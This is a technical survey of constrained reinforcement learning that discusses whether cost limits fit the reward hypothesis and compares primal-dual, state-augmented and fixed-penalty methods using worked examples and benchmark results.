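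This has the same structure as the strict preference for the coin toss in the two-room example, but the reason for it is easier to defend. When each room benefits a different person, the designer may value equal chances without confusing a constraint with a penalty.

The standard defence of independence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw differs from never having had a chance, so the coin toss leads to different outcomes from the two sure options, and independence no longer requires indifference between the toss and those options. The designer's history would then have to record that a fair draw took place. This defence works, but if designers may add to an outcome whatever explains their preference, including the probabilities that produced it, they can reconcile almost any preference with independence, and the axiom rules out very little.

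In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) instead applies the independence axiom only to randomness that the environment imposes, not to the agent's own choices, because keeping options open can have value. From this and further axioms about choice, Pitis derives a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β > 0 controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. The value of a choice is then the average value of its options under these probabilities, plus 1/β times the entropy of the probabilities. With β = 1 and two equally good options, choosing between them is worth 0.69 more than having the environment toss a coin. An entropy bonus therefore violates independence only if the axiom also covers the agent's own choices.

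Pitis's result permits some preferences for randomising but does not justify a cost limit. If cost has weight w, going left in the two-room example is worth 9(1 − w) and going right is worth 0, so the agent goes left with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−9β(1 − w))). Combining this weight with the entropy bonus can single out a policy for any limit strictly between 0 and 0.9, which the weight alone cannot do. The designer must still calculate the weight from the limit, and the policy randomises because the agent values choice, which a CMDP does not reward. Pitis also acknowledges that one of the further axioms, which ties an action's probability to the value lost by removing it, is a strong assumption.

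### Objectives without an exchange rate

A single reward must fix the rate at which one objective trades off against another. In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their claim is about how intelligence arises and the reward hypothesis is about what goals are, but both assume a scalar reward. Silver and his co-authors write that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

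Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some of the best compromises cannot be reached with any choice of weights. Suppose a third room in the two-room example gives reward 0.4 and cost 0.5 per step. It beats the right room only if the weight on cost is below 0.8, and it beats the left room only if the weight is above 1.2, so no weight makes it best. Yet it is the best deterministic choice when the cost limit is 0.45. This argument fails if the agent may randomise, because tossing a coin between left and right has the same expected cost as the third room and a higher expected reward (0.45 against 0.36). The problem of ties remains, however, at the weight that supports the coin toss.

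Their other example is a lexicographic ordering, in which any reduction in cost outweighs any gain in reward. Such preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity, because a mixture with even a small chance of extra cost can never match an option without it. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner developed a utility theory without continuity in 1953, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents an axiomatic framework for lexicographic MDPs. In a finite environment, a large enough penalty on cost still selects the lexicographically best policies, but it cannot reproduce the full ranking.

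Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that pain and hunger operate on different timescales and that the value of food depends on how hungry an animal is. This evidence is weaker, because the reward for food can depend on hunger if the state includes it. Hamidi and Deacon, who otherwise side with the critics, make the same point. The practical arguments are stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change and can explain which trade-off it made. These are reasons to keep objectives separate during design, even if a single reward could represent the final goal.

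A designer who has no exchange rate between two values rejects completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be incomparable. Hamidi and Deacon add that no common scale ranks grass against grasshoppers, but an ecosystem does not choose between them, so this is not an incomplete preference in the theorem's sense. A small improvement to one option can show whether a person is indifferent between two options or cannot compare them. Someone who is indifferent should prefer the improved option, whereas someone who cannot compare them may remain undecided.

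### Definition and evidence

Nobody in this debate disputes the theorem, or that limits on expected cost can violate independence and continuity. If "coherent" means satisfying the five axioms, the view is true by definition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh openly make a similar choice of definition, equating goals and purposes with rational preferences. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the objectives that Markov rewards cannot express are unreasonable, or are reasonable despite violating the axioms.

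Evidence can settle what designers want when they write down a limit. Suppose the reward in the left room doubles from 1 to 2 per step. A designer who really wants to maximize reward minus a penalty of 1.5 per unit of cost would switch from always right to always left, while one who wants an expected cost of at most 0.45 would still choose the coin toss. Another test is to show designers the reversal and see whether they change their minds. If they replace the limit with a penalty or with a utility for each run, the CMDP misstated their goal. If they understand the reversal and keep the limit, the axioms do not describe what they want, and their goal is incoherent only if coherence is defined as satisfying those axioms.

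## The view that reward maximisation suffices if the reward changes during training

Whatever the axioms imply, a designer who keeps a limit on expected cost can meet it with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. Zahavy and colleagues prove that any algorithm that maximises a reward can serve as a subroutine for minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure. In general, no fixed reward singles out the solutions, so the method uses a sequence of rewards, each computed from the agent's behaviour so far. The average of the resulting occupancy measures approaches a solution.

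Reward has a smaller role here than in the reward hypothesis. The designer states the goal as an objective function or a constraint, and the rewards are intermediate values in the calculation. The main difficulty is deployment, because the guarantee covers the average of the policies from training, not the last one.

### A game between a policy player and a cost player

The Fenchel conjugate f* turns the problem of minimising f over the occupancy polytope into a two-player game with payoff

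L(d, λ) = λ · d − f*(λ).

The cost player chooses λ, a cost for each state-action pair, to maximise the payoff. The policy player chooses the occupancy measure d to minimise it, which for a fixed λ means maximising the reward −λ. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game does not depend on which player chooses first, and it equals the lowest achievable value of f.

Zahavy and colleagues' algorithm plays this game for K rounds:

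1. In round k, the cost player computes λᵏ from the occupancy measures of the earlier rounds.
2. The policy player receives the reward −λᵏ and returns a policy with occupancy measure dᵏ.
3. After K rounds, the algorithm returns the average d̄ of d¹, …, dᴷ.

It is called a meta-algorithm because the designer still has to choose an algorithm for each player. The cost player can use "follow the leader", which picks the λ that would have done best against all earlier rounds. This λ is the gradient of f at the average occupancy measure so far. The cost player can instead use mirror descent, which moves the previous λ a small step in the direction that raises the payoff. The policy player can solve each problem fully, which is called a best response, or update its policy once.

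The guarantee depends on each player's average regret, which is how much worse the player did per round than it would have done by always making the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose the policy player's average regret is at most ε and the cost player's is at most δ.

1. The value f(d̄) is the payoff of the best single λ against d̄. Because the payoff is linear in d apart from a constant, this equals the average payoff of that λ against d¹, …, dᴷ.
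2. That average exceeds the average payoff in the actual game by at most δ.
3. The average payoff in the actual game exceeds that of the best single d by at most ε.
4. An optimal d* gives a payoff of at most f(d*) against every λ, so the best single d gives at most f(d*) on average.

Therefore f(d̄) ≤ f(d*) + ε + δ. Standard algorithms for both players have average regret that shrinks as 1/√K, so the error does too. A policy player that knows λᵏ before choosing can play a best response, which has no positive regret. The bound also assumes that the gradients of f are bounded, which keeps the rewards bounded.

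Every round contains a reinforcement learning problem, so counting rounds underestimates the work. If the policy player solves each problem almost exactly, reaching an error of ε takes at best about 1/ε³ interactions with the environment. UCRL2, an algorithm that plans with the most favourable transition probabilities its data allow, needs about 1/ε² interactions if it makes one update per round. Both figures assume that the cost player knows the occupancy measures exactly. Estimating them from fresh samples for every policy would raise the UCRL2 figure to 1/ε³, and Zahavy and colleagues only conjecture that reusing old samples avoids this.

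### Exploration and imitation as instances of the game

If the cost player uses follow-the-leader and the policy player plays a best response, the game becomes the Frank-Wolfe method, which Hazan and colleagues used for exploration. When the objective is state entropy, the reward in state s is −ln d̄(s) − 1, where d̄(s) is the average occupancy of s under the agent's past policies, so the reward falls as those policies visit s more.

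Suppose the first policy in the two-room example always goes left. The right room then has an average occupancy of zero and an infinite reward, so the second policy goes right. (A smoothed version of entropy keeps the reward finite, as the guarantee requires.) The two rooms now give equal rewards. If the third policy goes left, the average p is 2/3, and a step earns −0.49 in the left room and 0.20 in the right, so the fourth policy goes right. If ties always go to the left room, the policies alternate forever.

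After an even number of rounds, the average p is exactly 1/2 and the entropy of the average reaches its maximum of 0.949. The entropy is 0.898 after three rounds and 0.931 after five. For odd K the gap to the maximum is about 0.45/K², so in this example the average converges much faster than the 1/√K bound. Each individual policy is still deterministic and has an entropy of only 0.325. To deploy the average, the designer can draw one of the K policies at the start of each run, or use the ratio formula to recover a stationary policy from d̄. The first option requires storing all K policies, and the second requires a table of occupancies, which is impractical in large problems.

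Zahavy and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng's first algorithm for imitation is essentially the same method. The reward in each state is the expert's occupancy minus the learner's average occupancy. In the two-room example, if the expert goes left 70% of the time, the first ten policies go left, right, left, left, right, left, left, right, left and left, and their average matches the expert exactly. Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm also reweights all the earlier policies in every round. It finishes the same example after two rounds, with a weight of 0.7 on always going left and 0.3 on always going right.

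GAIL, Ho and Ermon's imitation method, replaces the table of occupancies with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a visit came from the learner or the expert. The discriminator acts as the cost player, and the policy player makes one reinforcement learning update per round. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence and no entropy bonus, the reward in a state is ½ ln((d + d_E)/(2d)), where d and d_E are the learner's and the expert's occupancies. A learner that goes left 90% of the time would get −0.06 per step in the left room and 0.35 in the right, which draws it back towards the expert's 70%, where both rewards are zero. DIAYN, a skill-discovery method, uses an objective of the same form but maximises it, so each skill moves away from the average of all skills. This makes the problem non-convex, so the guarantee no longer applies.

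The paper's experiments test an exploration constraint. The agent has to maximise reward while keeping the entropy of its occupancy measure above half the maximum. In Deep Sea, the test environment, only one exact sequence of actions leads to a positive reward. Impala, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, did poorly. With the entropy constraint, it did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, which estimates uncertainty by training several networks. Zahavy and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept on simple grid worlds with an untuned agent. The constraint helps in Deep Sea because it makes the agent visit more states, so the result is weak evidence about other constraints, such as limits on cost.

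### Adjusting the price of a cost limit

For a constrained MDP, the cost player only has to adjust one number per limit, the Lagrange multiplier w. The policy player maximises reward minus w times cost, and after each round the cost player sets

w ← max(0, w + η (expected cost − limit)),

where η is the step size. Methods that adjust the policy and the multiplier together in this way are called primal-dual methods. In the two-room example, the best response switches from left to right at w = 1. With a limit of 0.45, η = 1 and w = 0 at the start, the first six rounds are as follows.

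| Round | Multiplier | Policy | Expected cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.45 | left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.35 | right | 0 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.9 | left | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 1.35 | right | 0 | 0.6 |

After that the policies keep alternating, and after 100 rounds the average cost is 0.459. The average cost has to approach the limit because each update adds η times the gap between cost and limit to w, and cutting off negative values can only raise w. After K rounds, the average cost therefore exceeds the limit by at most the latest multiplier divided by ηK, or 1.35/K here. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 1 but would not stop the alternation, because the best response switches rooms as soon as w crosses 1.

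None of the 100 policies is a good one to deploy. 51 of them exceed the limit by 0.45 each, and the other 49 stay below it by 0.45 each. The violations add up to 22.95, but subtracting the slack leaves a net violation of only 0.9. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller et al., 2024) addresses this error cancellation, which is still common in measures of success. For example, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) defines the total violation as a sum in which slack offsets excess. Cancellation is harmless if the agent trains in a simulator and the designer deploys only the average. If the agent learns on real equipment, each of the 51 violations has real consequences.

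### Which player should move slowly

Many designers try to stop the oscillation by giving the policy and the multiplier very different step sizes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that most of them slow down the multiplier when they should slow down the policy. If the multiplier changes slowly, the policy has time to adapt fully to each value, and a fully adapted policy is generally deterministic. The multiplier settles down, but the policy keeps jumping between extremes.

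The post therefore recommends updating the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. In the two-room example, the multiplier quickly rises above 1 whenever p is above 1/2, which pushes p down, and quickly falls whenever p is below 1/2, which lets p rise again. Because p changes little each time, its swings around 1/2 shrink. The recommendation is based on Danskin's theorem. Suppose the multiplier is always the best response to the policy, so that the payoff depends only on the policy. Under certain conditions, the gradient of this payoff is the ordinary gradient with the multiplier held fixed at that best response, so an algorithm can follow it without working out how the multiplier will change.

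The post simulates a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent chooses the probability x of the first action and must minimise x subject to x ≥ 1/2. It uses step sizes of 1/k for the slow variable and 1/√k for the fast one, where k is the number of updates. When the policy is the slow variable, x converges to 1/2, but slowly and with oscillations at first. If the multiplier is slow instead, x keeps swinging between its extremes. The argument is also incomplete, because the best multiplier is infinite whenever the policy violates the limit, which breaks the conditions of Danskin's theorem. A slow multiplier is adequate when a single deterministic policy solves the constrained problem and is strictly best for multipliers near the final one.

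### Methods whose final policy converges

The policy jumps at w = 1 because every policy is optimal there. An entropy bonus on the action choice, with weight τ, removes this tie. In the two-room example, the best response is then the same as in Pitis's model with β = 1/τ, so p falls smoothly from almost 1 to almost 0 as w rises. With τ = 1, η = 0.4 and w = 0 at the start, p is 0.98 in round 4, 0.77 in round 6 and 0.503 in round 9, then settles at 1/2. The designer can then deploy the last policy. In this example, the process converges only if the step size η is below about τ. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the policies would again alternate between almost always going left and almost always going right.

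Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove guarantees for methods of this kind in discounted problems with any number of limits. Their algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers. It first holds the multipliers fixed and improves the policy, with the entropy bonus included, using one or more updates of the standard natural policy gradient algorithm. It then adjusts each multiplier according to how far the expected cost is from the limit, and shrinks the multipliers slightly towards zero, which speeds up convergence. At the end, it fixes the multipliers and optimises the policy once more for deployment.

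The guarantees give the number of policy gradient computations the algorithm needs to reduce both the loss of reward and the violation of each limit to order ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number is 1/ε² if the algorithm solves the first step almost exactly every time. With only one policy update per multiplier update, it is 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε^3.5 if the algorithm first finds a nearly optimal policy for the initial multipliers. With that start and K policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 2.75 for two updates and about 2.4 for three. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as much computation with that start and one update, and 4 times as much if the first step is solved almost exactly. Lu and colleagues give Müller and colleagues' rate, which covers only runs of fixed length, as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much computation.

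They assume that some policy meets every limit with a margin. The smaller the margin, the larger the multipliers may need to be. Unlike most earlier guarantees, theirs do not require every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, a condition that the two-room example fails. On a problem with one state and two actions, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating while their method converged.

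The main theorems assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. The safe step size for the multipliers is proportional to τ(1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a thousand times smaller. The final policy may also exceed a limit slightly, so a designer who cannot accept any excess in expected cost should train with a somewhat tighter limit.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

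Another remedy is to keep the oscillation and use it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a monitoring problem with three states, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent moves to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. In the long run it must spend at least 1/3 of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability in every state is optimal, and the agent then spends exactly 1/3 of its time in each state.

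With multipliers w₁ and w₂ on the two requirements, each step earns 1 in R₀, w₁ in R₁ and w₂ in R₂, apart from a constant. The best policy depends on the multipliers:

- If both are below 1, the agent alternates between R₀ and whichever other state has the higher multiplier.
- If the larger of the two is above 1, the agent goes to that state and stays there.
- If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

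Every policy in the first two cases violates at least one requirement, and the multipliers in the third case don't distinguish the right policy from any other.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent learns a single policy that takes the current state and the multipliers as inputs and maximises the weighted reward for any multiplier values. No multiplier updates take place at this stage. After deployment, the policy itself no longer changes, but the multipliers do:

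1. Start with all multipliers at zero.
2. Follow the policy for T₀ steps with the current multipliers.
3. Raise the multiplier of each requirement that fell short during those steps, lower the others in proportion to their surplus, but never below zero, and return to step 2.

Each multiplier therefore records how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. When the shortfall in R₁ pushes w₁ above both 1 and w₂, the agent goes to R₁ and stays until w₁ has come down. In the simulation, the probability of staying in R₁ jumped between 0 and 1, but the share of time spent there averaged 1/3.

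Their theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, that any one-step reward differs from its requirement by at most B, and that the average reward over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. Under these assumptions, the long-run average of the run itself meets every requirement with probability 1. The expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size of the multipliers. Halving η halves this bound but makes the agent slower to react to a shortfall.

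This guarantee is stronger than one on expected cost because it applies to each individual run. It is possible because the agent can make up for a shortfall later in the same run, as the machine does by alternating between fast and slow. In the two-room example, an agent that has gone left stays there whatever the multiplier does, so it cannot make up for a shortfall and the third assumption fails. If the designer carries the multiplier over from each run to the next, the agent alternates between left and right across runs, and the limit holds on average over many runs but not in each one.

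Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mention averaging the policies as an alternative, but note that this is difficult when a policy is a set of trained parameters, because averaging the parameters does not average the policies. As with any mixture, the average must also be over occupancy measures rather than action probabilities.

Running ordinary primal-dual training after deployment would also satisfy the requirements on average, but the agent would have to relearn its policy at every switch. In the simulation of the monitoring problem, the policy took about 8,000 rollouts to change after the multiplier crossed 1. In a larger test, an agent in a square area had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The augmented policy met all the requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. This test was not demanding, because the requirements used only half of the agent's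 time and the task had no other objective.

The reward itself can stay fixed if the state keeps a record of the violation. Yu and colleagues add a variable z to the state, equal to the total violation so far minus the total surplus. In each step the agent receives

r(s,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the updated total. The function Φ is zero if z is negative, quadratic for small positive z and linear after that. An agent that is ahead of its requirement can therefore use up some of its surplus without a penalty, while one that has fallen behind pays more for each further violation, up to a maximum rate. When the agent adds up these rewards over a run, all intermediate values of Φ cancel, and what remains is the original total reward minus Φ at the final z.

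They prove that, with high probability, the net violation and the shortfall in reward relative to the best stationary policy are both of order √T after T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so both shrink as 1/√T per step. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can always get back to any state that matters in the long run, and that the amount of slack the requirement allows is known in advance. Under these conditions, a fixed reward on a larger state space achieves what a changing reward does on the original one. Memory helps here, unlike in the two-room example, because the limit applies to an average within one run.

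### Following the gradient of a general utility

Policy gradient methods change the reward continuously instead of in rounds. If F is a differentiable utility and θ a parameter of the policy, the chain rule gives

dF/dθ = Σ (∂F/∂d(s,a)) (∂d(s,a)/∂θ), summed over all pairs.

The gradient of the objective F with respect to the policy parameters is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward equal to ∂F/∂d(s,a) at the current policy. For state entropy in the two-room example, the gradient with respect to p is 0.9 ln((1 − p)/p). At p = 0.8 it is −1.25, so gradient ascent lowers p, and at p = 1/2 it is zero. Frank-Wolfe computes the reward from the average of past policies and then switches to a policy that is optimal for that reward. A gradient method computes the reward from the current policy and changes that policy slightly, so with small enough steps the last policy converges to p = 1/2 and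 the designer does not need an average.

Entropy and similar objectives are not generally concave in the policy, so a gradient method could stop at a poor policy. This does not happen at a policy that reaches every state and gives every action a positive probability, if the designer can set each state's action probabilities separately. Small changes to such a policy can produce any small change in its occupancy measure, and a utility that is concave in that measure is already at its maximum if no small change can improve it. Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a policy gradient method for general utilities that finds each gradient by solving a separate Fenchel-type game. Zahavy and colleagues object that the method's convergence guarantee requires solving every game exactly, while the practical algorithm solves them only approximately.

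The utility itself may be wrong. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the agent maximise its worst-case performance over a set of plausible utilities. In the two-room example, if the reward could be in either room, the best policy is the coin toss, as it was when each room benefited a different person.

Liu and colleagues treat constrained MDPs as a special case where the uncertain quantity is the multiplier. They require only that the set of multipliers contain an optimal one, which guarantees the right optimal value but not the right policy. In the two-room example with a limit of 0.45, the optimal multiplier is 1. If the set is [0, 1], every policy with p of at least 1/2 has the same worst-case value of 0.45. If the set is [0, 2], only p = 1/2 reaches 0.45. The set therefore has to extend beyond the optimal multiplier so that violating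 the limit lowers the worst-case value.

The first algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations, but only to a policy that small changes cannot improve. It also requires the utility to be strongly concave in the uncertain quantity. A cost limit does not meet this requirement without an extra term, because the Lagrangian is linear in its multipliers. The second algorithm removes the requirement by keeping each update close to a reference point, but it is also designed to find only an approximate local optimum.

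In large environments, a policy usually has far fewer parameters than there are states. Lu and colleagues extend their guarantees to policies whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of given features. The rate of 1/ε^3.5 still holds, but only if the error that the features introduce is at most of order ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, that is about 0.0001, ignoring constants, and a designer cannot easily check this in advance.

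Each new objective normally requires a new round of training with its own sequence of rewards. Bagatella and colleagues avoid this by pre-training a family of policies and searching it for one that suits the new objective, but the search requires good estimates of the policies' occupancy measures.

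## The view that constraints should be stated rather than priced into the reward

Many researchers in constrained reinforcement learning think, mostly for practical reasons, that a designer should state a limit on cost rather than choose a fixed weight for it and train an ordinary agent. People can agree on a limit before training and check afterwards whether the agent meets it, whereas the weight needed to meet it depends on how the environment behaves and changes from task to task. Algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier need the limit as an input and find the weight themselves.

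This argument can hold even if the reward hypothesis is true. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that even if a single reward function captures a goal, it may be too complex for a person to write down.

### Choosing an outcome or a price

OpenAI's 2019 post *Safety Gym*, which introduced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

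An invented example shows why a fine is harder to choose than a limit. Suppose careful driving completes 10 trips a day without collisions, while fast driving completes 12 trips with an average of 0.1 collisions. At $10 a trip, fast driving earns more after fines if the fine is below $200 per collision. On wet roads, where fast driving causes 0.2 collisions a day, it earns more only if the fine is below $100. A fine of $150 produces fast driving in the dry and careful driving in the wet, which the designer cannot predict without knowing the collision rates. A limit of 0.05 collisions a day allows the same collision rate in both conditions.

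If a collision really costs $150, however, the fixed fine gives the right behaviour, because fast driving is worth the risk only in the dry. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, accept that penalties suit preferences and quantities that a designer is willing to trade off. They object to fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements because the penalised problem may have a different solution from the constrained one, the right coefficient takes a lot of work to find, and a penalty lets training trade the requirement away.

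Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to specify safety. They argue that a designer cannot convert a safety requirement into the correct penalty weight and check it before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a fixed weight does not keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. Stating a limit does not guarantee safety during training either, because a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

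A simpler argument for stating constraints is accountability. A team that lowers a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that should have no fairness gap between groups. With a penalty, its developers can accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy and then report only the accuracy. If they have stated a limit, others can check whether the classifier meets it, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Much of this benefit comes from publishing the limit, though, and a team could do that, train with a fixed penalty and test the finished model against the limit.

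Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. OpenAI listed safe transfer between tasks as a problem it still wanted to investigate.

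### Thresholds with a readable meaning

A threshold can be as arbitrary as a weight if the cost has no natural unit. Roy and colleagues mention a study of simulated robots in which the researchers had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what costs were typical before they could choose limits.

Roy and colleagues use indicator costs, which equal 1 when the agent shows a particular behaviour and 0 otherwise. The expected normalised cost, Σ c(s,a) d(s,a), is then the share of time in which the behaviour occurs. A designer who wants the agent to stay out of lava 99% of the time sets the limit on being in lava to 0.01. The cost in the two-room example is already an indicator for the left room, so a limit of 0.45 allows the agent to spend at most 45% of its discounted time there. In practice, Roy and colleagues check their limits without discounting, so every step counts equally.

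An indicator gives the limit a clear meaning, but the designer still has to decide whether to set it at 99% or 99.9%. The indicator also doesn't measure severity, since a step at the edge of the lava counts as much as a step in the middle.

### The cost of finding a weight

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find suitable penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each kind of violation and tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

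All seven agents met the marker requirement when it was the only one, and many also did well at the task. When the researchers added the lava requirement, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

With adaptive multipliers, agents solved the task under any one of five requirements. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five at once, the agent met them but stopped making progress towards the goal. They fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent learned fastest when the multiplier for this added constraint could also increase the weight on the main reward. In a larger game world with uneven terrain and buildings, an agent trained this way completed the task and met four requirements after up to 50 million steps.

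The comparison is not entirely even, because each agent in the grid search trained for 3 million steps while the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million. Some of the fixed-weight agents may have needed more time, but the full search over three penalties already used about a billion steps. The results suggest that grid search quickly becomes impractical as requirements are added, though a better search strategy might find good weights with fewer runs.

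Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared fixed and adaptive weights on six simulated robots. Their primal-dual method, RCPO, can handle limits on quantities other than discounted sums, such as average motor torque or the probability of a crash. The agent trains on the discounted sum of costs as a stand-in, because standard algorithms can learn to predict it, while RCPO adjusts the multiplier using the original quantity, measured over whole runs. The researchers prove that if every local minimum of the stand-in meets the limit, RCPO converges to a policy that also meets it. They do not prove that this policy earns the highest possible reward.

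In the robot experiments, average torque had to stay below 25%. The fixed weights were 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table compares RCPO with whichever fixed weight gave the most reward while meeting the limit.

| Robot | Torque, fixed weight | Reward, fixed weight | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2.4% | 11.7 | 24% | 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3364.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
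| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26% | 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | none met the limit | – | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1012.2 | 15.2% | 1031.5 |

RCPO met the limit on three robots and exceeded it slightly on the other three. Its advantage is greatest for HalfCheetah, where the fixed weights that met the limit produced almost no forward movement. However, Tessler and colleagues tried no weight between 0.00001 and 0.1, and HalfCheetah's average torque was 40.8% at the lower weight and 13.9% at the higher one. A weight in that gap might have come much closer to the 25% limit.

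The adaptive method, RCPO, clearly failed on Walker2d. An agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward. Since that agent's policy satisfies the constraint, an optimal solution to the constrained problem would have earned at least as much. Stating the right problem therefore does not ensure that the algorithm finds a good solution.

Ramirez and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, though on a classification task rather than reinforcement learning. They required the classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, both as fixed penalty coefficients and as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. No coefficient brought the average within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The other five were so small that the multiplier did not grow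 enough before training ended. At the target, the Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the coefficient that came closest.

The 14 smallest coefficients gave an average probability of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a suitable coefficient. In another test, they required at least half of a neural network's parameters to equal zero. They found a suitable coefficient after seven training runs by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, whereas a constrained method can need only one run. Updating the multiplier made each run about 5% slower in the classification task and less than 2% slower in a sparsity test. Stating the limit therefore saves a moderate amount of work when there is one requirement, and probably more when there are several, because the designer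 would otherwise have to choose all the coefficients together.

### What a weighted reward can reach

A defender of weighted rewards can accept all of this evidence and still say that constraints mainly help with tuning. The trade-off frontier gives the highest expected reward for each limit on expected cost. In a finite Markov decision process with one cost, the frontier consists of straight segments that meet at corners, and its slope never increases as the limit rises. Each corner can be reached by a deterministic policy and is the only best point on the frontier for some range of weights.

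A weighted reward can therefore single out the corners of the frontier but not the points between them, which generally require randomising. This matters a great deal in the two-room example, because the frontier has just two corners and the best one within a limit of 0.45 earns no reward. If a larger problem has many corners close together, the best one within the limit may earn almost as much as the constrained optimum, so the designer would lose little by using the right fixed weight.

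Ramirez and colleagues argue that in non-convex problems a suitable weight may not exist. In their example, the designer chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty of c sin x moves the minimum to an end of the range, π/2 if c is below 1 and 0 if c is above 1. At c = 1 the two ends tie, and the constrained solution has a higher penalised objective than either.

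If ε is 0.5, the constrained solution has an objective value of 0.866. Tossing a coin between the two ends lowers the expected objective to 0.5 and still meets the limit on average, because sin x and cos x both have an expected value of 0.5. The example therefore shows a problem with fixed penalties only when the designer has to commit to a single x. A company whose model must fit into a phone's memory has to commit in this way, because it gains nothing from a random choice between a model that is too large and one that is unnecessarily small. In reinforcement learning, the same difficulty arises when the designer requires a deterministic policy.

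In this example, the Lagrangian method fails to converge with plain gradient updates, so Ramirez and colleagues add damping, which makes the multiplier respond to changes in the violation as well as its size. The damped version found the constrained solution at the limits they tested, but it adds another setting to tune.

### Safety Gym and unstable multipliers

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, was an early attempt to keep neural network policies within their limits throughout training. It modifies TRPO, which restricts how far each update can change the policy. CPO calculates the penalty coefficient from scratch at every update instead of adjusting a multiplier gradually.

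Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym partly to compare such methods. It has 18 main environments, which combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object, and incurs a cost when it does something unsafe, such as running into clutter. The layout changes at the start of every episode so that agents cannot memorise a route. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's reward, whether that policy meets the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training, which includes accidents while the agent is still learning.

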